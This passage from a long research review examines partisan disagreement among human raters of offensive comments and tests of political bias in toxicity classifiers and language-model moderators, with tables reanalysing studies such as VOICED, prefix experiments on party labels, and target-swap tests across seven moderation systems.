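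| Classifiers and Democrats | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Classifiers and Independents | 0.17 | 0.02 | −0.02 |

On general politics, Democrats, Republicans and Independents agreed with each other moderately at best, but every pair of groups agreed more than any group did with the classifiers. On abortion, Independents and Republicans agreed about as much as they did on general politics, while Democrats agreed with neither. On guns, no two groups agreed at all.

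Weerasooriya and colleagues read the negative kappas as a sign of considerable disagreement. But with 600 comments, chance alone can move kappa by about 0.08 in either direction, so values from −0.01 to −0.04 are indistinguishable from zero. Kappa would be strongly negative if Republicans were offended by exactly the comments that Democrats found harmless.

Agreement no better than chance is surprising, even among people with different politics. People who disagree about gun law can usually still recognise crude abuse, and one would expect Independents to agree somewhat with at least one party. Careless rating, a fault in the data or a very low base rate could also reduce all three kappas to zero.

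The study describes 37 batches of 30 comments, which exactly accounts for the general set, but gives few details of how people rated the other 1,200. The most useful check would be to measure how much raters within each party agree on each topic. If Democrats agree with each other about gun comments but not with Republicans, the divide is political, but if they don't agree with each other either, the labels are mostly noise. The published comparison of raters with their own party isn't split by topic, but VOICED includes individual labels, so other researchers could calculate this.

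*Hope vs. Hate* (Pofcher, Homan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people with different politics can still partly agree on how to label comments about a heated subject. It used comments about LGBTQ+ news from the same three channels. One Democrat, one Republican and one Independent labelled each of 3,750 comments as positive, negative, neutral or irrelevant towards LGBTQ+ people. Kappa was 0.41 between Democrats and Republicans, 0.48 between Democrats and Independents, and 0.40 between Republicans and Independents. The task was different, and irrelevant comments may be easy to agree on, but the subject is about as divisive as guns.

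*Illusory interparty disagreement* (Solomon, Hall and colleagues, 2024) describes a survey experiment about which hate speech to censor. The parties substantially agreed, but partisans mistakenly believed that they disagreed. Hate speech is narrower than offensive language, so this result doesn't contradict the low kappas on general politics, but it does make it harder to believe that the parties have no common ground on guns.

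### Guessing what offends the other party

Weerasooriya and colleagues call a rater's guess about whether a comment would offend another group "vicarious offense". Moderators often have to make this guess because they can't ask the people a comment might offend.

The guesses were poor. On general politics, Democrats' guesses about Republicans matched Republicans' own verdicts with a kappa of 0.37, only slightly better than the 0.34 for Democrats' personal verdicts. Republicans guessing about Democrats did about as well, at 0.38. Independents matched Republicans slightly less well when they guessed (0.35) than when they gave their own verdicts (0.39).

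Democrats and Independents agreed with each other (kappa = 0.49) about what would offend Republicans more than either group agreed with Republicans themselves. A moderation team with no Republicans could therefore look fairly consistent while misjudging what Republicans find offensive.

The abortion comments are a more extreme case. Republicans and Independents agreed with each other on what would offend Democrats (kappa 0.57), but their guesses had no relation to what Democrats reported (−0.05 for Republicans and 0.00 for Independents). The two groups could share a stereotype of Democrats, or something could have gone wrong with the Democrats' labels on abortion, which did not match anything else in the study.

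### What each group wanted removed

A person can find a comment offensive without wanting it removed. Each group's figure below is a share of the comments that group marked as offensive.

| Group | General politics | Abortion | Guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 23% | 23% | 23% |
| Republicans | 23% | 21% | 26% |
| Independents | 17% | 21% | 14% |

Weerasooriya and colleagues conclude that Republicans are slightly less tolerant on guns and Democrats on abortion, but the parties differ by only two or three percentage points. If a group marked 300 of the 600 gun comments as offensive, a figure of 23% of those 300 would have a margin of error of about five points either way. The lower figure for Independents on guns is more likely to reflect a real difference. Each group also started from a different set of comments, so equal percentages could still mean very different removals.

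The low overall level fits the findings of *Toxic Speech and Limited Demand for Content Moderation on Social Media* (Pradel, Zilinsky and colleagues, 2024). In experiments with 5,130 and 3,734 Americans, participants saw toxic posts aimed at various groups, including partisan ones. Few wanted action against incivility or intolerance. A narrow majority wanted the post removed or the account suspended only when the post threatened violence against a minority group.

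False claims divide the parties much more. *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts* (Appel, Pan and Roberts, 2023) put the probability of wanting a false headline removed at 0.69 for Democrats and 0.34 for Republicans. This matters for offensive language because some raters seem to count falsehood as offence. For example, one comment in the VOICED study claimed, without profanity, that hardly anyone dies of Covid, and Democrats found it offensive while Republicans did not. Defining offensiveness to include misinformation, as Yu and colleagues' Korean prompts do, would probably bring this larger partisan gap into the labels.

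### How raters' beliefs shape their labels

Which party is stricter seems to depend on the kind of comment.

For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues had 641 Americans rate how offensive they found 15 posts. Five contained swearing, five were in African American English, and five expressed prejudice against Black people without swearing. More conservative raters tended to find the prejudiced posts less offensive (a correlation of −0.37) and the swearing more offensive (0.17). Ratings of the prejudiced posts correlated more strongly with raters' scores on a scale of racist beliefs (−0.51) and with the belief that hate speech does harm (0.45) than with conservatism.

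Sap and colleagues' first study used only five posts of each kind, so they ran a second with 571 posts and 173 raters. Raters with more racist beliefs still tended to find prejudiced posts less offensive, but political leaning was no longer a statistically significant predictor of those ratings. However, conservatives rated posts in African American English as more offensive than liberals did.

These patterns could produce a topic bias without any party loyalty. Suppose comments about guns contain a lot of swearing, while comments about immigration contain more prejudice expressed without swearing. A mostly conservative group of raters might then judge the gun comments strictly and the immigration comments leniently, and a classifier trained on their labels would reproduce both tendencies.

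*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021), a much larger survey, found a smaller role for politics. It collected ratings of 107,620 comments from 17,280 Americans. Conservatives and liberals had almost the same odds of calling a random comment toxic, once the model accounted for religion, age, experience of harassment and other traits. The odds were 1.84 times as high for people who considered religion very important as for people who considered it unimportant.

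Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, reanalysed these ratings by comparing people who had seen the same comment. On a scale from 0 to 4, liberals rated comments 0.21 points less toxic than conservatives did. The model included age, education, race, gender and sexual orientation but not religion, which may be why party mattered more. Conservatives were also more likely to want a comment removed, but this difference disappeared when they controlled for how toxic each rater had found the comment.

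Party explains little of the disagreement in these data. Krippendorff's alpha for the removal decisions was 0.14, so people often disagreed with others who shared their politics.

Kumar and colleagues also examined the comments on which Perspective API differed most from their raters. Of the 100 comments whose toxicity it overestimated most, 82% contained profanity that the raters didn't mind. Of the 100 it underestimated most, 17% were political messages that the raters found toxic. One of these called the Republican Party a bunch of clowns. The raters' average score for it was equivalent to 0.75, while Perspective gave it 0.48, below the cut-offs researchers usually choose.

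These 17 comments came from the extreme end of the scale, so they don't give a false-negative rate for political attacks. Kumar and colleagues also didn't sort them by which party they attacked. The comments are consistent with classifiers' tendency to react to swearing and miss insults in ordinary words.

### One classifier, two verdicts

If groups of raters disagree, the same classifier can look fair by one group's labels and biased by another's. Suppose opponents and supporters of tighter gun laws each write 400 comments, and the opponents swear in 100 of theirs and the supporters in 40. A classifier flags every comment with swearing and nothing else.

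One set of reference labels comes from strict raters, who regard all swearing as offensive, and the other from lenient raters, who regard half of the swearing on each side as harmless. Neither group objects to anything else.

| | Opponents | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Comments flagged | 100 of 400 | 40 of 400 |
| False-positive rate, strict labels | 0% | 0% |
| False-positive rate, lenient labels | 14% | 5% |

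By the strict labels, the classifier makes no mistakes, and it flags opponents more often because their base rate is higher. It wrongly flags opponents almost three times as often as the other side when judged by the lenient labels. The results differ because the lenient raters view swearing differently and opponents swear more, not because those raters are biased against either side.

The real difference between the parties is probably smaller. In VOICED's general set, Republicans marked 94% of the comments containing one common swearword as offensive, and Democrats marked 88%. If those rates applied to all the swearing in this example, the gap between the two sides' false-positive rates would be about 1.3 points using Republican labels and 2.5 points using Democratic ones. Switching from Republican to Democratic labels would still roughly double the measured bias, even though the classifier's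 output is identical.

Taking a majority vote of all the raters doesn't avoid the problem, because the result depends on who is in the majority. In a group like the pilot study's, which was 66% Democrats, the Democrats could decide every label they all agreed on.

### Newer models against partisan raters

Pofcher and colleagues tested three language models on their LGBTQ+ comments without training them on any of the labels. The table gives the share of each group's labels that each model matched.

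| Model | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.6% | 58.6% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 51.4% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Mistral (7B) | 53.5% | 52.6% | 49.5% |

All three models matched Republican raters least often, three to four points less than they matched Democrats. Pofcher and colleagues take this as a sign that the models are closer to liberal raters' views. The gap could also arise if the Republican raters were less careful, because any model would then match them less often, whatever its politics. The study had only one rater from each group per comment, so it can't measure how consistent each group was.

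Another experiment partly supports the political explanation. The researchers trained a separate model on each group's labels and compared the results on 150,000 new comments. Kappa was 0.67 between the Democratic and Independent models, but only 0.57 between the Republican model and either of the others. Random labelling errors tend to average out in training, so part of the difference is probably systematic. For example, the Republican model labelled a comment criticising the military's transgender ban as negative towards LGBTQ+ people, while the other two labelled it positive. However, noisier labels could also explain the difference by producing a worse model.

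For hate speech, there is a test with larger models. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, had six models and 34 people label posts on X about the 2024 US election. Measured against the majority of the human raters, kappa for hate speech ranged from 0.28 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.46 for GPT-4o. Pairs of human raters averaged 0.32, so the best model agreed with the majority more than people typically agreed with each other. (A majority is an easier target, because it smooths out individual oddities.)

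Raters further to the right applied the hate-speech label more often. The trend was weak, with a correlation of about 0.14, and it appears statistically certain because the analysis treated some 3,000 judgments as independent when only 34 people made them. Three of the 34 were Republicans and six called themselves conservative, so one or two unusually strict people could account for much of the trend. The majority labels also reflect very little Republican opinion, and Wang and colleagues did not score the models against each party's labels separately.

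Researchers can also tell a model to imitate a partisan rater. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) found that models given different political personas flag hate speech differently. This shows how models respond to an instruction, but testing whose judgments they follow without a persona requires a comparison with real partisans. Pofcher and colleagues made that comparison, but they used small models that are now about two years old and asked about support for LGBTQ+ people rather than offensiveness. Researchers could test current models more directly on the gun and abortion comments in VOICED, if the labels prove reliable within each party.

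## Political cues and false positives on harmless comments

Some classifiers flag harmless comments because of their subject. To test for this, researchers can take comments that people have judged harmless and change only a political cue, such as the supposed writer's party. If the flag rate rises, so does the false-positive rate, and differences in base rates can't explain the increase.

### How a subject becomes a sign of abuse

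Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, found that keyword searches had introduced topic bias into a widely used training set of 16,165 tweets. Many of the tweets the searches returned were about whether women should be football commentators, and a large share of those were sexist. As a result, "football", "announcer" and "commentator" appeared almost exclusively in tweets labelled abusive.

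Wiegand and colleagues trained a simple classifier on this set and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them, although at most 5% were abusive. The false-positive rate was therefore at least 68%, even if the classifier caught every abusive tweet.

The bias raised the classifier's scores in ordinary tests because the test tweets came from the same skewed set. Its F1 there was 0.80, but it fell to 0.75 when the researchers removed 25 topic words from the data. On five other datasets, F1 was between 0.53 and 0.62. Topic probably wasn't the only problem. Two accounts had written more than 70% of the sexist tweets and a third had written 99% of the racist ones, so the classifier may have partly learned those three people's habits.

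Not every dataset has this problem. Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020), in *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, studied a set of largely randomly chosen tweets, plus some chosen for negative sentiment and offensive words. They used a structural topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, called topics, and treats each tweet as a mixture of them. The model also estimates how a topic's share of a tweet varies with other information, here the human label and the probability that the tweet was in African American English.

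Davidson and Bhattacharya's topic model found 30 topics in 75,023 tweets. Only two were strongly associated with abusive labels, and both consisted mainly of swearing. American politics was a separate topic. Another topic, on the Syrian civil war and other conflicts, was about equally common in abusive and normal tweets. The researchers didn't train a classifier, but one trained on these labels would be unlikely to learn to treat politics as offensive. It might well learn a racial bias instead, because one of the swearing topics was much more common in tweets that were probably in African American English.

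The two datasets differ in more than how their builders chose the tweets, so Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, compared sampling methods within a single source. One of their sources was Civil Comments, an archive of about 1.8 million comments from news sites, labeled by crowd workers. Abusive comments made up 8.1% of random samples and 13.6% of samples where every comment contained the name "Trump". Razo and Kübler concluded that the source of the text can affect a dataset more than the sampling method does.

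Their scores also imply that a classifier trained and tested on the random samples wrongly flagged 1.0% of harmless comments, while one trained and tested on the Trump samples wrongly flagged 1.8%. The larger share of abusive comments in the Trump training data is a more likely reason than the name "Trump", which can't have been the cue because every comment in those samples contained it.

### Harmless comments without rude words

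Prompted large language models don't depend on one small labelled dataset, so an odd choice of search terms is less likely to distort them. They could still learn to associate politics with hostility from their vast training data. In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for this association in several models.

They first checked a simpler explanation, that models flag harmless comments because they contain rude words. They took 30,000 Civil Comments comments that crowd workers had not labelled toxic and used a language model to find the 1,381 that contained insults, slurs or profanity. Then they asked GPT-4o whether each of the 30,000 was toxic.

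GPT-4o flagged 49% of the harmless comments with rude words and 5.6% of those without. Harmless comments without rude words still made up 70% of the false positives because there were far more of them.

The form of the question mattered too. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a rating from 1 to 5 and counted 4 or more as toxic, it flagged only 0.9% of the comments without rude words. Counting 3 or more as toxic raised this to 15%.

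### Topic Association Analysis

Wang and colleagues tried asking the models why they had flagged harmless comments, but the answers were mostly stock phrases about insulting or belittling someone. They therefore developed an indirect method, Topic Association Analysis, and applied it to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B:

1. Collect up to 5,000 false positives from each model, using only comments that have fewer than ten words and no rude ones.
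2. Ask the same model who most likely wrote each comment, and in what situation. This prompt doesn't mention toxicity.
3. Use topic-modelling software to find recurring topics in the answers. This produced 17 topics, including debate, sport and politics. The researchers added eight more: four racial groups, men, women, Democrats and Republicans.
4. Convert each comment, scenario and topic into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure how similar the topic is to the scenario and to the original comment.

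For example, GPT-4 Turbo wrongly flagged the comment "Silence would suit you better." When asked for a scenario, it described someone replying to another user in a heated online debate. The comment doesn't mention a debate, so the scenario is probably closer to that topic than the comment is.

For a topic t, a comment c and its scenario s, the relevance gap is

g = similarity(t, s) − similarity(t, c).

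The Topic Amplification Index for topic t and model m is the share of comments with a positive gap minus the share with a negative one:

I(t, m) = P(g > 0) − P(g < 0).

The index runs from −1 to 1. If the scenario is closer to politics than the comment is in 80% of cases, and further away in 20%, the index is 0.6. Wang and colleagues calculate these shares from a smoothed curve. The index measures how often a topic becomes more prominent, not by how much.

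A model might bring politics into its scenarios for all kinds of comments, so a high index alone doesn't connect politics with mistakes. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure with 5,000 harmless comments that each model had correctly passed. They subtracted the second index from the first:

ΔI(t, m) = I(t, m) for false positives − I(t, m) for correctly passed comments.

If the index for politics is 0.6 for false positives and 0.4 for passed comments, this contrast is 0.2. A positive contrast means the topic becomes more prominent more often in the scenarios for wrongly flagged comments than in those for passed comments.

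All three models had clearly positive contrasts for debate, conspiracy and politics. The contrast was negative for education and much weaker for race than for politics. Both parties became more prominent in the false-positive scenarios, Republicans more so than Democrats. GPT-4 Turbo made fewer mistakes overall than the other two models but had stronger contrasts for politics, debate and conspiracy.

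### Why the scenarios don't reveal the models' reasons

A scenario is new text that the model writes in response to a different question. There is no evidence that a similar scenario played any part in the original verdict, and Wang and colleagues say the scenarios shouldn't be read as faithful explanations.

*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) makes a similar point about the reasoning that models write down. It describes a test in which agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% to 0% when the prompt attributed the statement to "a person from China". The model explained that a Chinese person would be expected to share the government's position. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't prove that the model reached its rating that way.

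The contrast could also come from differences in wording between wrongly flagged comments and passed ones. Many of the wrongly flagged comments are curt or sarcastic. A person might also guess that "Silence would suit you better" came from an argument, and people often argue online about politics. A model that flags curt comments could therefore have a positive contrast for debate and politics without treating either as toxic.

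Some of the false positives may not be mistakes. One of the paper's examples is "Just say no to knuckle dragging hunters in 2016", which many people would call an insult. If the crowd workers missed insults like this more often in political comments than in other comments, the models would appear oversensitive to politics when they were right.

Another problem is that the 17 topics came from the scenarios for false positives, which makes a positive contrast for them more likely from the start. The eight topics the researchers chose themselves don't have this flaw, so the results for Democrats and Republicans are somewhat more trustworthy than the result for debate.

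### Adding a party to the same comment

To test for a causal effect, Wang and colleagues randomly chose 5,000 harmless comments from Civil Comments and put one of five short prefixes before each. Each model rated every comment with every prefix, using the 1-to-5 scale and the same cut-off of 4. The false-positive rates were:

| Prefix | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
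| "In a discussion about something, someone commented:" | 0.60% | 0.98% | 5.56% |
| "In a discussion about workplace, a colleague commented:" | 0.74% | 1.34% | 5.02% |
| "In a discussion about politics, a politician commented:" | 0.86% | 1.88% | 6.16% |
| "In a discussion about politics, a Democrat commented:" | 0.60% | 1.36% | 5.74% |
| "In a discussion about politics, a Republican commented:" | 0.76% | 2.14% | 6.62% |

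The first prefix is the neutral baseline. The next table gives the change from it in percentage points, with the standard error after the ±. A change of more than about two standard errors is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Speaker | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague | +0.14 ± 0.08 | +0.36 ± 0.13 | −0.54 ± 0.22 |
| Politician | +0.26 ± 0.07 | +0.90 ± 0.16 | +0.60 ± 0.27 |
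| Democrat | 0.00 ± 0.06 | +0.38 ± 0.14 | +0.18 ± 0.28 |
| Republican | +0.16 ± 0.07 | +1.16 ± 0.17 | +1.06 ± 0.30 |

The Republican prefix more than doubled GPT-3.5 Turbo's false-positive rate, an increase of nearly seven standard errors, and raised Llama's by about 3.5 standard errors. The evidence for GPT-4 Turbo is much weaker. It flagged 38 comments with the Republican prefix and 30 with the neutral one. Judging by the standard error, roughly ten comments gained a flag and two lost one. A difference that depends on about a dozen comments could be due to chance, especially in a table with twelve comparisons.

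The Democratic prefix had a clear effect only on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the increase was a third as large as for the Republican one.

Finding a bias between the parties requires comparing the two party prefixes with each other. The paper gives no standard error for that gap, but the published figures limit how large that error can be. Every condition uses the same comments, so if a comment is flagged with one party prefix but not the other, one of those two results must differ from the result with the neutral prefix. The standard error of the gap is therefore at most about √(a² + b²), where a and b are the standard errors for the two parties in the table above.

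| | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican rate minus Democratic rate (points) | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Largest likely standard error (points) | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Gap divided by that standard error | 1.7 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

The gap is well beyond noise for GPT-3.5 Turbo, probably real for Llama, and uncertain for GPT-4 Turbo. The evidence for Llama is stronger because the same comments were used throughout. If the two Llama rates had come from separate samples, the standard error would have been 0.48 points, and the gap would have been less than two standard errors.

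These effects are small in absolute terms. GPT-3.5 Turbo would wrongly flag about eight more out of 1,000 harmless comments with the Republican label than with the Democratic label. On a large platform, that could still affect many people if the software had access to the writer's party.

### Speaker, topic and missing context

Wang and colleagues describe their results as an effect of topic, but the speaker seems to matter more. The Democratic prefix also mentions a discussion about politics, yet it made no difference to GPT-4 Turbo's rate and little to Llama's. With those two models, the larger increases came when the speaker was "a politician" or "a Republican". The topic might still have had an effect if the word "Democrat" canceled it out. Adding the prefix "In a discussion about politics, someone commented:" would separate the effect of the topic from that of the speaker.

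The comparison between politics and the workplace has the same weakness, because it changes both the topic and the speaker. The two party prefixes change only the speaker's side, so their results are evidence of a possible bias between political sides, not of a difference between topics.

Some of the extra flags may also be correct. The crowd workers labelled the comments without any prefix, and context can change what a short comment means. "Send them back" is harmless if it's about a pair of shoes, but it may not be in a political discussion. If a prefix makes the hostile meaning more likely, the original label is no longer a good reference. This does less to justify the gap between the parties, since a platform that promises to apply the same rule to everyone shouldn't flag the same words more often because a Republican wrote them.

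Finally, the experiment included only harmless comments, so it doesn't show how the prefixes affect the false-negative rate. The Republican prefix may make a model stricter in general, in which case the model would also miss fewer toxic comments. It would still be treating Republicans unequally, since it would be more likely to flag both their harmless comments and their abusive ones.

### Speaker labels in other experiments

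Party labels can have much larger effects on other judgments. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) gave four language models 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos. The models classified each statement as positive, negative or neutral towards immigration, first without a party name and then with each of four party names added.

The Greens' name made a positive label 13.9 percentage points more likely, while the far-right Freedom Party's name made it 15.9 points less likely. The names of the centre-left and centre-right parties also shifted the labels, though they had not in an earlier experiment with human coders.

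These effects are more than ten times as large as those of the party prefixes on toxicity, but the two tasks are quite different. A party's name helps a reader guess what a vague statement on immigration means. For example, "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" could imply more immigration or less. The name gives much less information about whether a comment is rude. Most harmless comments also score far enough below the toxicity cut-off that a small increase from the prefix doesn't change the result.

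A newer experiment suggests that the direction of such a bias can depend on the model's instructions. In *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026) took 1,075 posts on X by the leaders of Spain's three main parties and removed the leaders' and parties' names. They had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b play voters with a range of values and showed it each post both without an author and with each leader in turn named as the author.

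Naming Pedro Sánchez (centre-left) or Alberto Núñez Feijóo (centre-right) lowered average support by 0.10 on a scale from −1 (reject) to 1 (support), while naming Santiago Abascal (radical right) lowered it by 0.19. Each of the three names also made the posts seem more offensive to the simulated voters.

The averages don't show how the effect varied with the simulated voters' politics. Sánchez's name reduced support least among those on the left, and Feijóo's reduced it least among those on the right. A moderation prompt that gives a model a political point of view might therefore reverse the bias between parties.

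However, the task was to imitate voters, not to enforce a rule. Some pairings of post and leader also made little sense, such as a post speaking for the government under an opposition leader's name. A simple keyword check found that at least 46% of the posts were implausible for one or more of the leaders.

### Current models and the word "you"

The three models in the prefix experiment are well out of date, and nobody appears to have repeated the party comparison on the models that platforms might choose today. Recent work shows that newer classifiers still wrongly flag harmless text, sometimes in ways that could look like topic bias.

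*TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested Qwen3Guard, a classifier that screens requests to chatbots, on text from Taiwan. Of Qwen3Guard's 21 false positives, 18 concerned politics. This is consistent with oversensitivity to politics, but it isn't a false-positive rate, and it could also happen if most of the harmless texts were about politics. The texts were questions to a chatbot and titles from a discussion board, which may differ from ordinary comments.

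In a much larger study, *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) traced false positives to a cause unrelated to parties, the use of "you" and related words such as "your". They ran Claude Haiku 5.5, a current Anthropic model, on 1.25 million comments from Civil Comments. Among comments that most crowd workers had not called toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those with no such words and 51% of those with four or more. Individual crowd workers, judged against the majority of the others, flagged 6% and 10%.

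Yue and Vance tested whether the words themselves were responsible by changing "you" to "they" or "them" and rerunning the comments. In a sample of clearly harmless replies from deeper in the discussions, Haiku's false-positive rate fell from 28.4% to 19.5%. For example, Haiku flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" but not the same sentence with "they". The change had an even stronger effect on Claude Sonnet 5.5, a larger model.

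This may also explain some of the false positives in the study by Wang and colleagues. Its examples include "Yes you are", "Can you read?" and "Silence would suit you better", which all address someone directly. Comments like these suggest a debate, so a model that is sensitive to "you" would produce much the same pattern of scenarios as one that associates debates with toxicity.

Haiku's false-positive rate was about 16 percentage points higher for comments that contained "you" or a related word, which could also create a difference between political topics. Yue and Vance found these words in 23% of harmless comments at the start of a discussion and 61% of those six or more replies down, so topics that provoke long arguments will tend to have more of them. Suppose that half of the harmless comments about guns contain these words, but only a quarter of those about defence. If nothing else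 differed, the false-positive rate would be about 4 points higher for guns, a bigger gap than any of the party prefixes produced.

Yue and Vance's method would also work for comparing political topics, though they didn't use it that way. When they compared comments with the same number of these words, Haiku's false-positive rate no longer rose with the depth of the discussion. If a gap in false-positive rates between guns and defence also disappeared under this comparison, the cause would be how people talk to each other about guns, not the subject itself. People discussing guns would still lose more harmless comments, but retraining the model to be less sensitive to political vocabulary wouldn't help them.

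## The same hostility aimed at different political groups

Researchers can change whom a comment attacks instead of who wrote it. "All Democrats are evil" and "All Republicans are evil" differ only in their target, so if a classifier flags one and passes the other, base rates can't explain the difference. This target-swap test measures how well a classifier protects each group, which differs slightly from how it treats that group's own comments. Some people attack their own party, but a classifier that blocks attacks on Democrats and passes the same attacks on Republicans will probably remove more comments by Republicans.

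### One insult, 125 groups

In the largest such test, Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, ran more than 1.3 million artificial sentences through seven moderation systems. They built the hostile sentences from four parts:

1. "All" or "Some".
2. One of 125 groups, 17 of them ideological.
3. A hostile phrase, such as "are criminals" or "are ruining our country".
4. An optional ending. There were 25 mild ones ("and we can't let them continue unchecked"), 25 strong ones ("and they need to be wiped out") and 20 specific calls to action ("Let's burn their building down").

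Using every combination gave 2 × 125 × 54 × 71 = 958,500 sentences, where 71 is the 70 endings plus the option of no ending. (The paper reports 55 hostile phrases, but its totals fit only 54.) Each group therefore appears in the same 7,668 sentences. The rest of the data is positive and neutral sentences about the same groups.

Two of the systems, from OpenAI and Mistral, are moderation endpoints, scoring services built for moderation. A third is Perspective API. The other four are general language models given a prompt: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. Newer models have since replaced them. At the time, Fasching thought it "highly likely" that the big platforms were using or seriously considering these systems or similar ones, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*.

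Averaged over all seven systems, hostile sentences about ideological groups scored well below those about race or sexual orientation:

| Category of target | Average score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Sexual orientation | 0.822 |
| Race | 0.786 |
| Gender | 0.769 |
| Religion | 0.737 |
| Ideology | 0.557 |
| Special interests, such as animal rights | 0.500 |

Part of this gap comes from the names the researchers chose for the groups. Five of the eight terms for sexual orientation are slurs, as are most of the 20 for race. A slur makes a sentence more hateful whatever follows it. The political terms are mixed too, and include Democrats and Republicans as well as Nazis, fascists and insults such as "libtards" and "cuckservatives". A fairer comparison would use only neutral names, such as "gay people" and "liberals".

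The hostile phrases also suit some groups better than others. "Need to go back to where they came from" is a familiar attack on immigrants, but it makes little sense when aimed at Democrats. If a model scores the second version lower, the reason may be this poor fit rather than political bias. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) avoids templates by having a language model rewrite existing sentences to target a different group, which can be political. One of its prompts specifies that the result must make sense in context and be as toxic as the original. This should produce more natural sentences, but someone has to check that they are still equally hostile.

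### "Woke people" on seven systems

Fasching and Lelkes discuss "woke people" in more detail than any other political example. The next table compares this group with Christians and with each system's average for all 125 groups.

| System | "Woke people" | Christians | All groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral endpoint | 0.943 | 0.970 | 0.943 |
| Mistral Large | 0.739 | not given | 0.797 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 | 0.58 to 0.71 |
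| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 | 0.58 to 0.71 |
| Perspective API | 0.508 | 0.588 | 0.514 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 | 0.569 |
| OpenAI endpoint | 0.417 | 0.814 | 0.58 to 0.71 |

Scores for "woke people" differ by 0.526 between the highest and lowest systems, which Fasching and Lelkes take as a sign of how much the choice of system matters. Most of this gap is not specific to "woke people", because the systems' average scores across all groups already differ by 0.429. Perspective API, for example, gives attacks on "woke people" almost exactly its usual score.

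OpenAI's endpoint is the exception, scoring an attack on "woke people" about 0.40 lower than the same attack on Christians and at least 0.17 below its own average. The difference is only 0.03 on Mistral's endpoint, but that endpoint scores nearly every hostile sentence close to 1, which leaves little room for scores to differ between targets. The small difference therefore doesn't show that Mistral's endpoint is more even-handed.

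### Why the scores are not on one scale

A score of 0.5 means something different on each kind of system. The endpoints return a confidence score for whether a text breaks a rule. Perspective API returns a toxicity score, which Fasching and Lelkes treated as a hate-speech score although it also covers ordinary rudeness. The language models rated each sentence from 1 (no hate speech) to 10 (extreme hate speech), and the researchers converted these ratings to a 0-to-1 range.

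The reported spreads for the language models are multiples of one ninth, which suggests that the ratings were converted by subtracting 1 and dividing by 9. If so, a rating of 5, which the prompt describes as "moderate hate speech", becomes 0.44. GPT-4o's average of 0.464 for "woke people" would then be a rating of about 5.2, slightly worse than moderate. Someone who read 0.464 as a level of confidence would instead think the model was undecided.

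The cut-offs also differ. Judging by its output, OpenAI's endpoint flags text at a score of about 0.40, while Mistral's does so at 0.629, so OpenAI's would flag a sentence that scores 0.5 and Mistral's would not. The language models' cut-offs also vary with the target. Mistral Large tended to flag sentences about Christians and "woke people" at scores of about 0.4 or higher, but sentences about Asians only at about 0.5 or higher. Sentences about one group can therefore score lower than sentences about another without being flagged less often. The paper concentrates on scores, although flag rates for each group would have been easier to compare.

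Comparisons within one system are safer than comparisons across systems, because the scale is the same for every target. Prompt wording is also unlikely to explain much. Fasching and Lelkes tried ten prompts on 1,000 sentences, and each model's results were consistent across prompts (Krippendorff's alpha above 0.9). Yu and colleagues used five prompts on Korean comments and found lower agreement (0.64), perhaps because real comments are harder to judge than sentences like "All [group] are monsters".

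### When a rule can justify the gap

A lower score for attacks on political groups may be correct. Fasching and Lelkes limit hate speech to attacks on protected characteristics, such as race, gender or sexual orientation. *xList-Hate* (2026), which breaks the judgment into a ten-question checklist, notes in one example that political affiliation is not a protected category. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) prompts a model to classify posts that are merely offensive or political as "non-hate".

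Under such a rule, a perfect classifier would flag "All Muslims are evil" and pass "All Republicans are evil". It would flag hostility toward religious groups far more often than the same hostility toward political parties, as intended. People may object to the rule, but the difference wouldn't be an error in the software.

The same argument can't justify a gap between Democrats and Republicans, since the rule protects neither. It also can't justify a gap in a classifier meant to detect offensive language in general, because an insult is offensive whoever it targets. The argument also covers only some of the test sentences. About 63% of the hostile ones (45 of every 71) end with a strong incitement or a specific call to action. A platform would normally ban a call to burn down a building under its rules on violence, whatever the target's politics. The endpoints score violence and harassment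 separately from hate, so a low hate score doesn't mean that such a sentence would get through moderation.

Fasching and Lelkes deliberately left a definition of hate speech out of the prompt to see what each model would treat as hate speech. Their data therefore can't show how much of the gap comes from a model's understanding of the usual rules and how much comes from bias. Running the same sentences under two rules, one that protects political affiliation and one that doesn't, would help separate the two. Any gap that remained under the first rule would need an explanation other than the model's understanding of the usual rules.

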